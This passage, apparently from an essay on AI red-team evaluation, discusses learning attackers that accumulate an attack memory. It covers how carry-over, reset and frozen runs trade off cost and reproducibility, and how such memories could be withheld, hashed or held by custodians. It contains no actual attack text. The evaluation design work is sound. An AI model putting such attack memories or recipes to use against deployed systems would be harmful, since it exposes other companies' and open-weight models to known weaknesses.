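Time is also a constraint, because the attacker in a carry-over run must finish each goal before starting the next. The four runs can take place at the same time, though, and in reset and frozen runs the individual goals can also run in parallel.

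The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists cost control as a design principle and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. For a learning attacker, the answer depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. One carry-over run can show that an attacker achieved 48 of 120 goals in one campaign, but not that this result is typical or that one target is safer than another. An evaluator comparing targets on a small budget would usually do better to spend the money on reset runs instead of carry-over runs.

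### Who gets the attack memory

A second laboratory needs the attacker's memory to repeat a frozen run exactly, and that memory may be too dangerous to publish. But evaluators can't always give up reproducibility. According to the network's guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility.

Reset runs from an empty memory largely avoid the conflict. The evaluator can publish their results with enough detail for others to repeat the runs, provided the attacker's code is safe to release.

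A partial solution for frozen runs is to publish the recipe for a memory (the code, practice goals and budget) but not the memory itself. Another laboratory could then build its own version and test whether the method reliably produces attackers of similar strength. It couldn't confirm the original score, because the new memory would contain different lessons. A good recipe also lets a malicious user build a working memory, so withholding the original may only delay misuse.

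An independent custodian could allow a closer check. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies keep unpublished test sets under controlled access, and they could also keep attack memories. A laboratory would give the custodian access to a target, and the custodian would run the frozen attacker against it and return the score. The original evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the memory, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if the file were altered. Outsiders could then confirm, without seeing the file's contents, that the custodian had used the original.

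This protects the memory only if the attacks stay secret. The target receives every attack, so its operator could record them. The custodian would have to run the target on its own computers or accept only operators it trusts.

The target's developer has the strongest case for seeing the memory, because it needs the attacks to fix the weaknesses. But once the developer has trained the target on those attacks, the same memory no longer provides a fair test. A low score might show only that the target has learned to refuse those particular attacks, so the evaluator has to build a new memory against the updated target.

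Publishing the evaluator's memory only after the developer has fixed the weaknesses reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The attacks may still work on other companies' models and on copies of an open-weight model that people downloaded before the fix. Later models may also be trained on the published memory, which would make it less useful for testing them. It is sensible for most evaluators to publish the reset results and the completed reporting list, share the memory privately with the affected developers, and leave a copy with a custodian who can repeat the frozen run.
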